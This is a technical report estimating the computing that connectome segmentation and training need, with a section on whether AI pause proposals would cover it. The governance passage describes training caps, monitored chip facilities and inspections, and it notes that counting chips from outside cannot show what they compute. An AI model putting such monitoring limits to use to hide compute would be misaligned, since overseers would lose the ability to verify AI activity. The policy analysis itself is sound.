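# How much computing connectome reconstruction needs, and whether limits on AI training would cover it

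## What connectome reconstruction involves and why AI limits might reach it

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a piece of nervous tissue and the synapses that connect them. A team in Cambridge published the first one in 1986, for the roundworm *C. elegans*, after imaging slices of the animal under an electron microscope and tracing its roughly 300 neurons by hand. The connectome of an adult fruit fly, which has 140,000 neurons, came almost forty years later and required a change of method. Neural networks now trace the neurons, and people correct the result. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the field (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), puts the cost per neuron at about $16,500 for the worm and roughly $100 for recent work on larval zebrafish.

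The networks that do the tracing run on the same chips as chatbots and other AI systems. Several laws and proposals limit the computing AI developers may use, or attach duties to its use, mostly out of concern about very capable general models. Whether such a limit would also cover a brain-mapping project depends on how much computing the project needs and what it is for.

### From tissue to wiring diagram

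The MICrONS consortium's reconstruction of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex is a convenient example because *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes each step. The consortium first recorded the activity of about 76,000 neurons while the living mouse watched videos. All the later steps used dead tissue. Technicians fix a brain with chemicals that preserve its structure, cut out the region they want and stain it, usually with osmium or another heavy metal, so that cell membranes show up under an electron beam.

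An automated blade then cut the mouse block into 27,972 sections, each nominally 40 nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre) thick. People supervised it in shifts around the clock for 12 days, ready to stop it, because losing several sections in a row interrupts the tracing of every neuron that crosses the gap. Five automated electron microscopes then imaged 26,652 of the sections over about six months, producing 2 petabytes (2 million gigabytes) of data.

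The images, stacked in order, form a 3D picture made of voxels, the 3D equivalent of pixels. Each voxel in the raw mouse data is about 4 × 4 nm across and 40 nm deep, the thickness of a section. Voxels have to be this small because the thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, are around 50 nm wide, and the gap between neurons at a synapse is 20 to 30 nm across. Zanichelli and colleagues say that researchers in the field usually ask for a resolution of 10 to 20 nm per voxel.

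Laboratories often process their images at a lower resolution than they recorded them. The MICrONS team worked on its aligned images at 8 nm instead of 4 nm, which left a quarter as many voxels. *Connectomic reconstruction from hippocampal CA3 reveals spatially graded mossy fiber inputs* (2025), a study of another part of the mouse brain, reports imaging at 3 × 3 × 45 nm and a segmentation at 18 × 18 × 45 nm, with voxels 36 times as large. Estimates of computing based on the microscope's resolution can therefore be more than ten times too high.

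Before tracing can start, software has to align the images. The usable part of the mouse dataset consisted of about 95 million image tiles. The team stitched these into whole sections, lined the sections up roughly, and then used neural networks to estimate, pixel by pixel, how far each section had shifted relative to its neighbour. This last step was necessary because the tissue had folds and cracks. Alignment corrected much of the distortion around the folds, but they were still the main cause of errors in the later reconstruction.

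The next step is segmentation, the main subject of this reference, which assigns each voxel to the neuron or other cell it belongs to. A flood-filling network does this by growing one neuron at a time from a seed point. In affinity-based segmentation, which the MICrONS team used, a neural network predicts which neighbouring voxels belong together, and a separate algorithm groups them. The first output usually consists of small fragments, which a step called agglomeration joins into larger pieces of the same neuron.

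Other networks search the same images for synapses. In the mouse cortex they found 524 million. In a sample checked against synapses that people had marked by hand, about 96% of the detections were real, and the software had found about 89% of the hand-marked synapses. It then identified the sending and receiving cells at each synapse. Laboratories increasingly want more than this. *Catena* (Mohinta, Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues, 2026) released a software suite that also segments organelles, tracks microtubules (thin structural filaments inside the cell) and infers which neurotransmitter a neuron uses. Each such task adds computing to the basic reconstruction.

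The last stage is proofreading, which corrects two kinds of mistake made by segmentation software. A split breaks one neuron into several pieces, and a merge fuses different neurons into one. Even a very low error rate is a problem, because an axon 1 mm long passes through 50,000 images spaced 20 nm apart. Merges are especially misleading in studies of connections. *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* (2025) includes a search for pairs of excitatory neurons joined by four or more synapses. The uncorrected data contained more than 10,000 such pairs, and about 97% of them were merge errors.

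People fix these mistakes by inspecting the images and traced shapes on a screen, then joining or cutting segments (*ConnectomeBench*, 2025). Schons (2026), in *Building Brains on a Computer*, puts the time at 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is larger and has many more branches. FlyWire, a reconstruction of the fly brain, took about three million edits, according to *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics* (2026). The mouse cortex reconstruction had received 1,046,656 edits by September 2024 and was still far from finished. Of the roughly 84,000 neurons that the team had separated from one another, 1,433 had proofread axons, and some of those axons were still incomplete.

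Manual proofreading accounts for more than 95% of the cost of an electron-microscope project, according to a figure cited by Zanichelli and colleagues. The strongest incentive in the field is therefore to automate it, and in *Autoproof*, Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained a model on past human corrections to do part of the work. This matters for an estimate of computing because replacing human checking with a neural network increases the amount of computing a project needs.

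Expansion microscopy is an alternative to electron microscopy for getting the images. Researchers embed the tissue in a gel that swells, enlarging it until an ordinary light microscope can resolve synapses. One group that did this with mouse tissue in 2025 segmented its images with flood-filling networks taken directly from electron-microscope work. A cheaper microscope would therefore leave the computing needed for segmentation roughly unchanged, unless the new images made neurons easier to tell apart. Some groups hope to achieve this by tagging each neuron with its own combination of coloured proteins.

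### Counting the operations

Neural networks use computing for training and for inference. During training, a program shows the network examples with known answers, such as a small block of tissue in which people have coloured in every neuron. The program measures how wrong the network's output is, adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and repeats this many times. Training compute is the total number of operations used to set the weights. The laboratory then runs the trained network on the rest of its images, and inference compute is the number of operations this takes. Doubling the volume of tissue to be mapped doubles the inference compute, but it may require no further training if the new tissue looks like the old.

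The unit for both is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Some limits on AI apply to the total number of operations and others to the rate. The H100, an AI chip from Nvidia, is a common reference point for the rate and can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers.

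No program keeps a chip busy all the time. The chip waits for data to arrive from memory or from other chips, and the fraction of the peak rate that it actually achieves is its utilisation. To convert a quantity of hardware into a quantity of computing, multiply:

FLOP = number of chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

One H100, with a peak rate of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, running for a day (86,400 seconds) at 50% utilisation performs 86,400 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5, or about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) assumes 50% utilisation in its estimates for training large AI models. Segmentation programs that have to read petabytes of images from storage may achieve considerably lower utilisation. If a laboratory reports only how many chips it used and for how long, multiplying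 these by the peak rate gives an upper bound on the FLOP performed.

For inference there is a second route, which starts from the tissue and needs no record of the hardware:

inference FLOP = tissue volume / voxel volume × FLOP per voxel

At a resolution of 10 nm per side, a cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ voxels, or one petavoxel, and a mouse brain of about 500 mm³ contains about 500 petavoxels. If the network used a million FLOP per voxel, a round number chosen only for illustration, processing the cubic millimetre would take 10²¹ FLOP. A hundred H100s at 50% utilisation deliver a combined 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and would finish in 20,000 seconds, or about five and a half hours.

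The total depends heavily on voxel size. With 20 nm voxels, the same tissue contains an eighth as many voxels and needs an eighth of the computation, if the computation per voxel stays the same. The computation per voxel is the least certain term, because it depends on the network's design and how often the network passes over the same spot.

### Why a pause on AI bears on brain emulation

Some people who want to stop the development of more capable AI want work on brain emulation to continue. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, has sought an international halt to progress toward smarter-than-human AI since 2023. Regulators may not be able to tell when it is safe to lift such a halt. In a footnote to its strategy update, MIRI (2024) gives an answer from Nate Soares, one of its senior researchers. He suggests that researchers could stop trying to build artificial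 general intelligence from scratch and instead pursue human whole-brain emulation or cognitive enhancement, where he thinks the risks are far lower and success is easier to recognise. Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky also think that humans should not try to align smarter-than-human AI at their present level of ability. They would rather humans were enhanced first, for instance by uploading, and then worked on alignment.

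Zanichelli and colleagues use "emulation" only for a model that matches a brain's outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics at some chosen level of biophysical detail. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer well but would not meet this definition. To build an emulation, researchers need much more than the connectome, or wiring diagram. They also need recordings of neurons in action and probably molecular detail that electron microscopy mostly misses.

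Running the finished model is a separate computing job, which the estimates here exclude. Schons estimates that even a simple model of a human brain would need about 20,000 GPUs (the H100 is one type of GPU). In 2024 researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 GPUs, at 1/120 of real-time speed. They extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan because no human connectome exists. Reconstruction is a finite job that a laboratory short of chips can spread over more months, but a model running at the speed of a living brain needs all its chips at once for as long as it runs.

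Some people who worry about AI don't want this exemption. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, grants that a complete human emulation would be very helpful. But it argues that a research programme is much more likely to solve only part of the problem, between 5% and 95%, and that this partial knowledge of how brains work would be used to make AI more capable. This seems a stronger objection to research on how neurons compute than to mapping their wiring, but each kind of research helps the other, so someone persuaded by the argument would want a halt to cover both.

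Another difficulty is that a pause meant to give emulation time to succeed would have to last for decades. Schons guesses that the first human emulation could arrive by the late 2040s on optimistic assumptions, give or take 20 to 50 years, and expects it to be a generic brain assembled from many people's data. The uploaded researchers that Soares and Yudkowsky have in mind would come even later. The pause's rules would therefore apply to connectome projects through most of their development.

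Those rules now exist in draft. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its governance proposals still calls for an "off switch", the capacity to monitor frontier AI development and restrict it if necessary. A draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, also at MIRI, goes further. It would cap the FLOP used to train a model, keep all but small groups of AI chips in monitored facilities, and have inspectors check whether the chips there are training new models or running existing ones. It makes exceptions for safe AI with a specific application, such as self-driving cars. Brain segmentation looks like a good candidate for a similar exception, but it uses the same kind of hardware as the AI the agreement would restrict. Google's researchers used thousands of its Tensor Processing Units, chips designed for AI, to reconstruct a cubic millimetre of human cortex. Counting those chips from outside would not show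 an inspector that they were processing images of neurons.

Whether a connectome project could go ahead under such limits depends on how many FLOP it takes to train the networks and to run them over a fly, mouse or human brain. It also depends on whether a given limit applies to training, to inference, or to the chips themselves, whatever they are used for. A project that needs modest compute for training but an enormous amount for inference could stay far below any cap on training and still need more chips than the rules allow outside a monitored facility.

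## Operations needed to segment one voxel

The computing needed per voxel depends mainly on the segmentation method. A flood-filling network (FFN), as Google ran it in 2018, uses about 3 × 10⁸ FLOP per voxel. Affinity-based segmentation uses a few million, roughly a hundredth as many. In a direct comparison from 2022, it was as accurate as the FFN on one measure and less accurate on another. A 2017 pipeline designed for speed on ordinary processors used fewer than 10⁵ FLOP per voxel. The choice of method can therefore change the estimate for a brain by a factor of several thousand.

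Each of these figures is the number of arithmetic operations in one pass of the network multiplied by the number of times the network passes over the same voxel. Flood-filling networks (FFNs) need so much computation mostly because they process each voxel dozens of times.

### How a flood-filling network traces a neuron

Earlier software used a neural network to mark the boundaries between cells, then used other algorithms to group the voxels within those boundaries into neurons. *Flood-Filling Networks* (Januszewski, Maitin-Shepard and colleagues, 2016) replaced these stages with a single network that traces one neuron at a time from the raw image. On a piece of songbird brain, this network was substantially more accurate than a staged pipeline built from strong methods of the time.

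The network takes in two numbers, or channels, for each voxel. One is the image brightness, and the other is a running estimate of the probability that the voxel belongs to the neuron being segmented. These estimates make up the object map. The network processes a block of 33 × 33 × 17 voxels at a time, called its field of view, and outputs an improved object map for that block. Voxels in the songbird images were twice as deep as they were wide, so the block covers roughly a cube of tissue.

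Tracing starts at a seed, a single voxel that the program marks as belonging to the neuron. The network extends the object map from the seed within its field of view, and the program copies the result onto a canvas that covers the whole volume. The program then checks the six faces of a small box around the centre of the field of view, which lie 8 voxels from the centre to the sides and 4 voxels in depth. If the highest probability on a face is at least 0.9, the neuron very likely continues in that direction, and the program adds the voxel with that probability to a queue of new positions for the field of view.

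The field of view then moves to the next position in the queue. The network runs again, with the current map as part of its input, and the program searches for more positions. It keeps a list of visited positions so that it doesn't return to them. When the queue is empty, the program groups all voxels with a probability of at least 0.9 into one segment and moves to the next seed.

Januszewski and colleagues chose the seeds by running an edge detector over the raw image and picking the points farthest from any suspected boundary, which usually lie well inside a neuron. They also biased the network against merges, which take people longer to fix than splits. Once the network has put a voxel's probability below 0.5, later visits can only lower it.

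Google's production version adds two steps, consensus and agglomeration. A single run can merge two neurons by mistake, but another run with different seeds or at a different resolution may not make the same mistake. In the consensus step, the software therefore runs the network more than once and keeps two voxels together only if the runs agree. This removes many merges but cuts neurons into more pieces, which agglomeration then joins. Google uses the FFN for agglomeration too, running it around places where two pieces meet to see whether one grows into the other.

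### Counting the operations of an FFN

Nearly all the arithmetic takes place in convolutions. In a 3 × 3 × 3 convolution, the program calculates each voxel's new value from that voxel and its 26 neighbours, multiplying each of the 27 old values by a weight and adding up the results. Between layers, Google's networks hold 32 channels per voxel instead of one. Each of the 32 new values depends on all 32 old values at all 27 positions, and each weight needs one multiplication and one addition:

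27 positions × 32 input channels × 32 output channels × 2 = 55,296 FLOP per voxel

Januszewski and colleagues needed at least 17 such layers for information from the edge of the field of view to reach its centre, and found that adding more did not help. A network of about 19 layers performs 19 × 55,296, or about 1.05 million, FLOP per voxel. This figure is slightly too high because the first layer has only two input channels.

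One run of the network covers 33 × 33 × 17 = 18,513 voxels and so takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. The field of view then moves by only 8 voxels sideways or 4 in depth, which means that most of the next block overlaps with the last one. If the network visited every position on a grid with this spacing, each voxel would fall within the field of view 18,513 / (8 × 8 × 4), or about 72 times. The count in practice is a little lower. Januszewski, Kornfeld and colleagues (2018), in *High-precision automated reconstruction of neurons with flood-filling networks*, put it at 59. They also give the extra cost of the production steps, a factor of 2.38 for consensus and 2.16 for agglomeration. Together:

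1.05 × 10⁶ × 59 × 2.38 × 2.16 ≈ 3.2 × 10⁸ FLOP per voxel

Without consensus and agglomeration the figure would be about 6 × 10⁷.

Running times provide a separate check on estimates made by counting layers. The FFN code that Google released takes about seven minutes to segment a sample cube of fly brain 250 voxels on a side, using one Nvidia P100, an older GPU with a peak of roughly 10¹³ FLOP/s. At peak speed, one run would use 2.7 × 10⁸ FLOP per voxel. The released network has 24 layers and a field of view of 33 × 33 × 33 voxels that moves in steps of 8, and calculating from these gives about 9 × 10⁷ FLOP per voxel. The two figures agree if the GPU ran at about a third of its peak speed, which is ordinary.

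Sheridan, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Local shape descriptors for neuron segmentation*, projected that 1,000 GPUs would need 226 years to run an FFN over a mouse brain. If each GPU delivers 10¹³ FLOP/s and the voxels measure 9 × 9 × 20 nm, as in their largest test volume, this comes to about 2 × 10⁸ FLOP per voxel. Their projection probably rests on Google's own speeds, so it is not fully independent, but either comparison would have revealed a tenfold error in the layer count. The factors for consensus and agglomeration are less certain because each project decides how many runs to combine and how many possible joins to test.

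### Affinity-based segmentation

Affinity-based segmentation keeps the older division into stages. For each voxel, a network predicts three affinities, the probabilities that the voxel belongs to the same neuron as its neighbour along each of the three axes. The network processes all the neurons in a block at once, so it needs to process each voxel only once, except where blocks overlap.

The usual network is a U-Net. Its first half repeatedly shrinks the image, so that later layers cover a wider area at lower resolution. Its second half enlarges the result and combines it with fine detail saved from the first half. Shrinking the image saves a great deal of arithmetic. Halving it along each axis leaves an eighth of the voxels, so a layer can have almost three times as many channels for the same number of operations. An FFN never shrinks its input, so every layer runs at full resolution.

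Ordinary algorithms then turn the affinities into neurons. The software finds points far from any boundary and grows a region from each. This step, called watershed, is meant to produce fragments smaller than whole neurons. The software then records which fragments touch and joins them in descending order of affinity, stopping at a threshold tuned on tissue that people have traced. These steps usually run on CPUs rather than GPUs.

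With this approach, a network can learn to predict most affinities well from only a few voxels around a membrane. It then fails at the rare places where the membrane is faint or cuts through the tissue at an awkward angle. These places barely affect its training score, but a single gap in a membrane can merge two neurons.

Sheridan and colleagues made the network use more of the surrounding image by training it to predict ten numbers, called local shape descriptors, as well as affinities. These numbers describe the part of the neuron around each voxel. One is the size of that part, three give the direction and distance from the voxel to its centre of mass, and six describe how it is stretched and oriented. The final segmentation doesn't need these numbers, but predicting them helps because the network must use its whole field of view to do so, and the same layers also produce the affinities.

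The version that needs the least computing uses one U-Net to predict both affinities and descriptors, which takes almost no more computing than predicting affinities alone. The most accurate version uses two U-Nets. The first predicts the descriptors, and the second predicts the affinities from the descriptors and the raw image. Sheridan and colleagues also tried a pair of U-Nets in which the first passed on affinities instead of descriptors, and this was no better than a single network. So the improvement came from the descriptors, not simply from doubling the computing.

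### Accuracy and cost compared with FFNs

Sheridan and colleagues ran their main test on about a million cubic micrometres of zebra finch brain, comparing each segmentation with 50 hand-traced neurons totalling 97 mm in length. They trained the affinity networks themselves but used a finished FFN segmentation from Google, because running FFN on these datasets took more computing power and expertise than they had.

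The first measure was variation of information, which is zero when two segmentations are identical and rises as they diverge. The two-network version of the affinity method scored 2.239 and the FFN 2.256, which is nearly the same. But the affinity method merged more neurons and split fewer, with merges contributing 1.436 to its score and 1.118 to the FFN's.

The second measure was expected run length, roughly the distance one can follow a neuron from a random point before meeting an error. The FFN was clearly ahead, with 16.7 micrometres against 13.5. This measure treats a whole neuron as wrong if it has merged with even a small fragment of another, which Sheridan and colleagues argue exaggerates the work needed to correct a merge. They designed a third measure that counts the corrections a person would have to make. They could not apply it to the FFN because it requires the intermediate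 fragments, which Google's finished segmentation did not include.

The claim that affinity-based segmentation is as good as an FFN therefore depends on how much work it takes to repair a merge. The comparison may also somewhat overstate how well the affinity method does against FFNs, since newer FFN segmentations probably existed by then. Results in two fly datasets were broadly similar to those in the songbird. A laboratory that chose the affinity method might have to put part of the saving into better proofreading, but this seems unlikely to use up a hundredfold difference in computing.

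Sheridan and colleagues counted operations on the GPU and found that even the version with two U-Nets needed about 100 times fewer FLOP than the FFN. They left out watershed and agglomeration for the affinity networks because these run on CPUs, where operation counts are unreliable. They also left out agglomeration for the FFN, although it takes substantial GPU work. If the factor of 2.16 applies, the difference between the complete pipelines is closer to 200-fold.

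The FFN figure without agglomeration is 1.05 × 10⁶ × 59 × 2.38, or about 1.5 × 10⁸ FLOP per voxel. A hundredth of this is 1.5 × 10⁶ FLOP per voxel.

The operation count of a typical U-Net gives another estimate. *NeuroSeg Meets DINOv3* (Cheng, Zhao and Cai, 2026) reports figures for two widely used 3D segmentation networks on a block of 64 × 64 × 64 voxels. nnU-Net takes 55.68 billion FLOP and MedNeXt takes 61.55 billion, or 210,000 to 235,000 FLOP per voxel. The paper uses light microscope images, but the type of microscope does not affect the number of operations. One pass of nnU-Net takes about a fifth as many operations per voxel as one pass of the FFN, even though nnU-Net has almost 28 million weights and the FFN only about half a million. This is because most of nnU-Net's weights act on shrunken images.

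Predictions are less reliable near the edge of a block because the network has no data from the tissue beyond it. If the software keeps only the central half of each block along each axis, it processes eight voxels for each one it keeps, which raises the computation for nnU-Net to about 1.7 million FLOP per voxel. Two such networks would need 3.4 million. Some software counts a multiplication and an addition together as one operation, and if these figures were counted that way, the true numbers would be twice as high.

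Both approaches give a few million FLOP per voxel. For affinity-based segmentation, a reasonable central figure is 3 × 10⁶ FLOP per voxel, with a plausible range from 10⁶ for a single compact network to 10⁷ for a pair of larger networks with generous overlap.

### A pipeline that used far less

Segmentation can take much less computation. *A Multicore Path to Connectomics-on-Demand* (Matveev, Meirovitch and colleagues, 2017) describes a system designed to let a single laboratory machine keep up with the fastest electron microscopes, which produce about a terabyte of images an hour. The system processed 473 gigabytes of mouse cortex, imaged at 3 × 3 × 30 nm, in 1.7 hours on a server with four 18-core processors and no GPU.

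Each processor has a theoretical peak of 1.44 × 10¹² FLOP/s, so four of them running for 1.7 hours could perform at most 3.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The dataset contained about 5 × 10¹¹ voxels, so the whole pipeline, from aligned images to neuron skeletons, used at most 7 × 10⁴ FLOP per voxel. The neural network took 38% of the running time, so it used at most 2.7 × 10⁴ FLOP per voxel.

The saving came partly from using a very small network. It processed one section at a time, with 4 × 4 convolutions and 8 channels. A layer with 8 channels in and 8 out needs 16 × 8 × 8 × 2 = 2,048 FLOP per pixel, 1/27 as many as an FFN layer, and the network had only four main layers. The first of these also halved the resolution of each image, which made the network four times faster without a significant loss of accuracy.

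Better programming also contributed. A simple implementation runs the network separately for every pixel, repeating most of the arithmetic for neighboring pixels. Matveev and colleagues reused these results and performed 284 times fewer operations for the same output. They also reached 70 to 80% of the processors' peak speed, compared with about 20% for a standard library. The FLOP count per voxel therefore depends on the software as well as the method, and a badly written program can use a hundred times more FLOP than necessary.

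Matveev and colleagues did not compare their pipeline with an FFN, so it is harder to say how much accuracy they gave up. Their variation of information was 1.65, better than the 1.99 of RhoAna, an earlier pipeline that needed several weeks on thousands of machines to process a terabyte. But their test volume was only 75 images, about 85 cubic micrometres of tissue, and they warn against relying on a single dataset. Sheridan and colleagues found that the ranking of methods on small volumes did not predict their ranking on large ones, and even the smallest region in their songbird tests was about 15 times as large as Matveev and colleagues' test volume. The 2016 FFN also beat a staged pipeline whose network processed several sections together, which Matveev and colleagues' network does not do. So 7 × 10⁴ operations per voxel is a useful lower bound for a rough segmentation, but a modern project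 that wants to minimize proofreading would probably not accept the result.

The same experiment gives a rough estimate of the CPU work that Sheridan and colleagues left out. Watershed, agglomeration and joining neighbouring blocks took 55% of the running time, which corresponds to at most 4 × 10⁴ FLOP per voxel. That is little more than 1% of the 3 million FLOP per voxel that a pair of U-Nets needs. These steps can still delay a project because they spend much of their time moving data.

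### Why some estimates are much lower

A 2026 forum post on whole-brain emulation assumes about 10⁵ FLOP per voxel for FFNs and 10³ for affinity-based methods, and uses the second figure to estimate the total for a human brain. Both figures look too low by a factor of about 3,000.

A single FFN layer with 32 channels takes 5.5 × 10⁴ FLOP per voxel, so 10⁵ FLOP would cover fewer than two of the real network's roughly 19 layers, applied once. If the 10⁵ estimate counted only one visit to each voxel and a single run, that would explain some of the gap, because repeated visits, consensus and agglomeration together multiply the computation by about 300. The estimate would still be about ten times lower than the million or so operations that the layers need for one visit.

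The affinity figure has the same error, since the post gets it by dividing the FFN figure by about 100, the factor Sheridan and colleagues reported. A thousand FLOP per voxel is not enough to run one layer of Matveev and colleagues' very small network at full resolution. A 3 × 3 × 3 convolution with 8 channels, a quarter of the FFN's width, takes about 3,500 FLOP per voxel. Someone could conceivably design a network that segments neurons well with 10³ FLOP per voxel, for example by processing most of the tissue at very low resolution, but the affinity methods in the 2022 comparison used far more.

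### Savings from lower resolution

The figures above are per voxel processed, so larger voxels reduce the total. At half the resolution, a network with the same number of layers needs the same number of operations per voxel, and its field of view spans twice the distance in the tissue, which can help it follow large structures.

The thinnest axons limit how far the resolution can be lowered. An axon 50 nm wide is five voxels across with 10 nm voxels but only two or three with 20 nm voxels, and the membranes between neighbouring axons become hard to see. Thick dendrites and cell bodies remain easy to recognise at much lower resolution, and they fill a large part of the volume.

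Coarse-to-fine processing exploits this difference. Google trains several FFNs at different resolutions and combines their segmentations by consensus. According to Sheridan and colleagues, this makes FFNs about five times faster. A speedup of this size could arise if, for example, a first pass at half resolution in every direction needed an eighth of the computation of a full pass and completed the segmentation of 92.5% of the volume. The full-resolution network would then process only the remaining 7.5%, so the total would be 12.5% + 7.5% = 20% of the original computation.

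A fivefold reduction across the whole FFN pipeline would lower the computation from 3 × 10⁸ FLOP per voxel to about 6 × 10⁷. The real saving may be smaller, because the factor of 2.38 for consensus may already include some runs at lower resolution. Sheridan and colleagues ran all their affinity networks at the highest resolution and expected the same approach to speed them up too. If it worked as well as it does for FFNs, affinity-based segmentation would need about 600,000 FLOP per voxel.

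Masks also reduce computation somewhat. Software can identify blood vessels, cell bodies and the fatty sheaths around some axons before segmentation, so the main network does not have to process them. Sheridan and colleagues used masks mainly to improve accuracy, which fell sharply on large volumes without them.

### Methods in use in 2025 and 2026

Recent projects still use both families. The MICrONS reconstruction of mouse cortex, published in 2025, is affinity-based, as is Catena, an open-source suite from 2026 that uses U-Nets with local shape descriptors. Mohinta and colleagues repeat the estimate that this method is about 100 times faster than an FFN, but report no new measurement. Catena's network design is essentially the one from 2022, so its neuron segmentation should still need a few million FLOP per voxel. The suite includes pretrained networks, which save training compute but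 do not reduce the compute needed for inference.

Google still uses FFNs. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* lists them among the company's tools and reports that adding synthetic neurons to the training data has made its system faster and more accurate. By April 2026 Google Research had a newer model, PATHFINDER, which segments the images, proposes ways to assemble the fragments into neurons, and checks whether the resulting shapes are plausible. The last two steps work on fragments and whole shapes, which are far fewer than voxels, so they may add little to the computation needed for segmentation. This depends on how many combinations the software tries, and for now it is safest to treat the older FFN figure as the high estimate.

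The table shows what these differences mean for a cubic millimetre at 10 nm resolution, which contains 10¹⁵ voxels. The last column assumes H100s at 50% utilisation.

| Method | FLOP per voxel | FLOP per mm³ | H100-days per mm³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFN with consensus and agglomeration | 3 × 10⁸ | 3 × 10²³ | 7,000 |
| The same with a fivefold coarse-to-fine saving | 6 × 10⁷ | 6 × 10²² | 1,400 |
| Affinities with local shape descriptors | 3 × 10⁶ | 3 × 10²¹ | 70 |
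| Matveev and colleagues' CPU pipeline | at most 7 × 10⁴ | at most 7 × 10¹⁹ | less than 2 |

A laboratory with a hundred H100s would finish the cubic millimetre in 70 days using the full FFN pipeline, or in about 17 hours using affinities.

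## Computing used to train the segmentation networks

Training one segmentation network takes roughly 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a single H100 could deliver in less than a day. A project trains many networks, often several times each, and might use a few times 10²¹ FLOP in all. Running the networks takes far more computing than training them. The full FFN pipeline needs 3 × 10²³ FLOP for one cubic millimetre. The main exceptions to these training figures are new models pretrained on very large collections of images. The largest of these models took about 10²³ FLOP to train.

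### Labelled tissue

Segmentation networks are trained on tiny labelled blocks. Google trained its 2018 FFN for the songbird brain on 148 million labelled voxels, about 0.02% of the volume. Sheridan and colleagues trained their affinity networks on 33 blocks of the same tissue, totalling about 200 cubic micrometres. The average block had the volume of a cube less than 2 micrometres on a side.

Labelling is slow work for experts. *TokenUnify* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes six labelled blocks of mouse brain totalling 1.2 billion voxels, about eight times as many labelled voxels as Google had for the songbird. According to the paper's 2025 version, labelling them took two experts six months.

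Correcting a network's output is quicker than painting voxels by hand. Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues (2025) used this approach to label their expansion-microscopy images in *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*. A network segmented a piece of mouse hippocampus, people fixed the split and merge errors, and the team repeated the cycle. This produced 68.6 billion labelled voxels, more than 400 times as many as in the songbird set, without anyone painting them by hand.

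### What happens during training

In each training step, the program usually picks several small patches at random from the labelled blocks and runs the network on them. It then adjusts the weights once, by the average of the changes that would reduce the error on each patch.

To train an FFN, the program cuts out a cube of 49 × 49 × 49 voxels and has the network segment the neuron at its centre. The cube is slightly larger than the network's field of view, so the field of view can move one step in each direction, which trains the network to continue from its own earlier output. Because the neuron may fill very little of a cube or nearly all of it, the program sorts the cubes into 17 classes by the fraction filled and draws equally often from each class. Training a U-Net is simpler, because the network processes each patch once and the program compares the predicted affinities with those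 calculated from the labels.

Working out the weight changes takes about twice as much arithmetic as running the network. At each layer, the program has to calculate how the error depends on the layer's weights, and also how it depends on the layer's input, so that it can continue to the layer before. Each calculation costs about as much as the original forward pass. This gives a total of three forward passes:

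training FLOP ≈ 3 × forward FLOP per patch × patches per step × steps

### An FFN trained on a supercomputer

*Scaling Distributed Training of Flood-Filling Networks on HPC Infrastructure for Brain Mapping* (Dong, Keçeli and colleagues, 2019) gives enough detail to fill in this formula. The team trained an FFN on Theta, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory, using one labelled cube of fly brain 520 voxels on a side, or 141 million voxels.

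Every node of the machine held a full copy of the network and processed its own share of the patches. After each step, the nodes averaged their proposed weight changes and all applied the same update. Google's published code instead had each machine send its changes whenever it finished, so some changes were calculated from outdated weights. This problem gets worse with more machines.

One of the Argonne runs used 1,024 nodes, 8 patches per node and 8,317 steps. The network had 24 convolutional layers and a field of view of 33 × 33 × 33 voxels. At 55,296 FLOP per voxel for each layer, the calculation is:

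forward FLOP per patch: 33³ × 24 × 55,296 ≈ 4.8 × 10¹⁰

patches: 1,024 × 8 × 8,317 ≈ 6.8 × 10⁷

training FLOP: 3 × 4.8 × 10¹⁰ × 6.8 × 10⁷ ≈ 10¹⁹

Dong and colleagues reported the patches, steps and layers, but the factor of 3 and the total are inferences. The resulting network was about as good as Google's FFN. It scored 0.107, compared with 0.097 for the FFN, on a standard error measure that runs from 0 (a perfect segmentation) to 1.

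With well-chosen settings, a single node trained on 10 to 12 patches per second, which comes to about 1.6 × 10¹² FLOP/s. That is some 30% of its peak rate of about 5.3 × 10¹² FLOP/s. This utilisation is plausible, which suggests that the count of operations per patch is about right.

Utilisation was much lower on the full machine. On 2,048 nodes, training ran at 1,008 patches per second, or about half a patch per second per node, which used little more than 1% of peak performance. Communication between nodes explains only part of the drop, since Dong and colleagues put the loss from scaling up at about a third. The large runs apparently did not use the best single-node settings.

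In another set of runs, 1,024 nodes brought the network to 95% accuracy in about four hours. At peak speed they could have performed 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in that time, but the measured patch rates suggest they performed between 1 and 1.5 × 10¹⁸. Estimating the training compute from chips and hours, assuming peak speed, would therefore give a figure more than fifty times too high.

Training on so many nodes also wasted some computation. Dong and colleagues found that training with large batches reached a given accuracy sooner but needed more patches. A laboratory with a few GPUs could probably train an equally good FFN over a longer time with less than 10¹⁹ FLOP.

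### A U-Net

The mouse dataset in TokenUnify allows a similar estimate. Chen and colleagues trained several affinity networks for 1,200 epochs on four of the six labelled blocks, which together contain 781 million voxels. An epoch normally means one pass through the training data. The patches measured 16 × 160 × 160 voxels, so one pass is about 1,900 patches and 1,200 passes are about 2.3 million.

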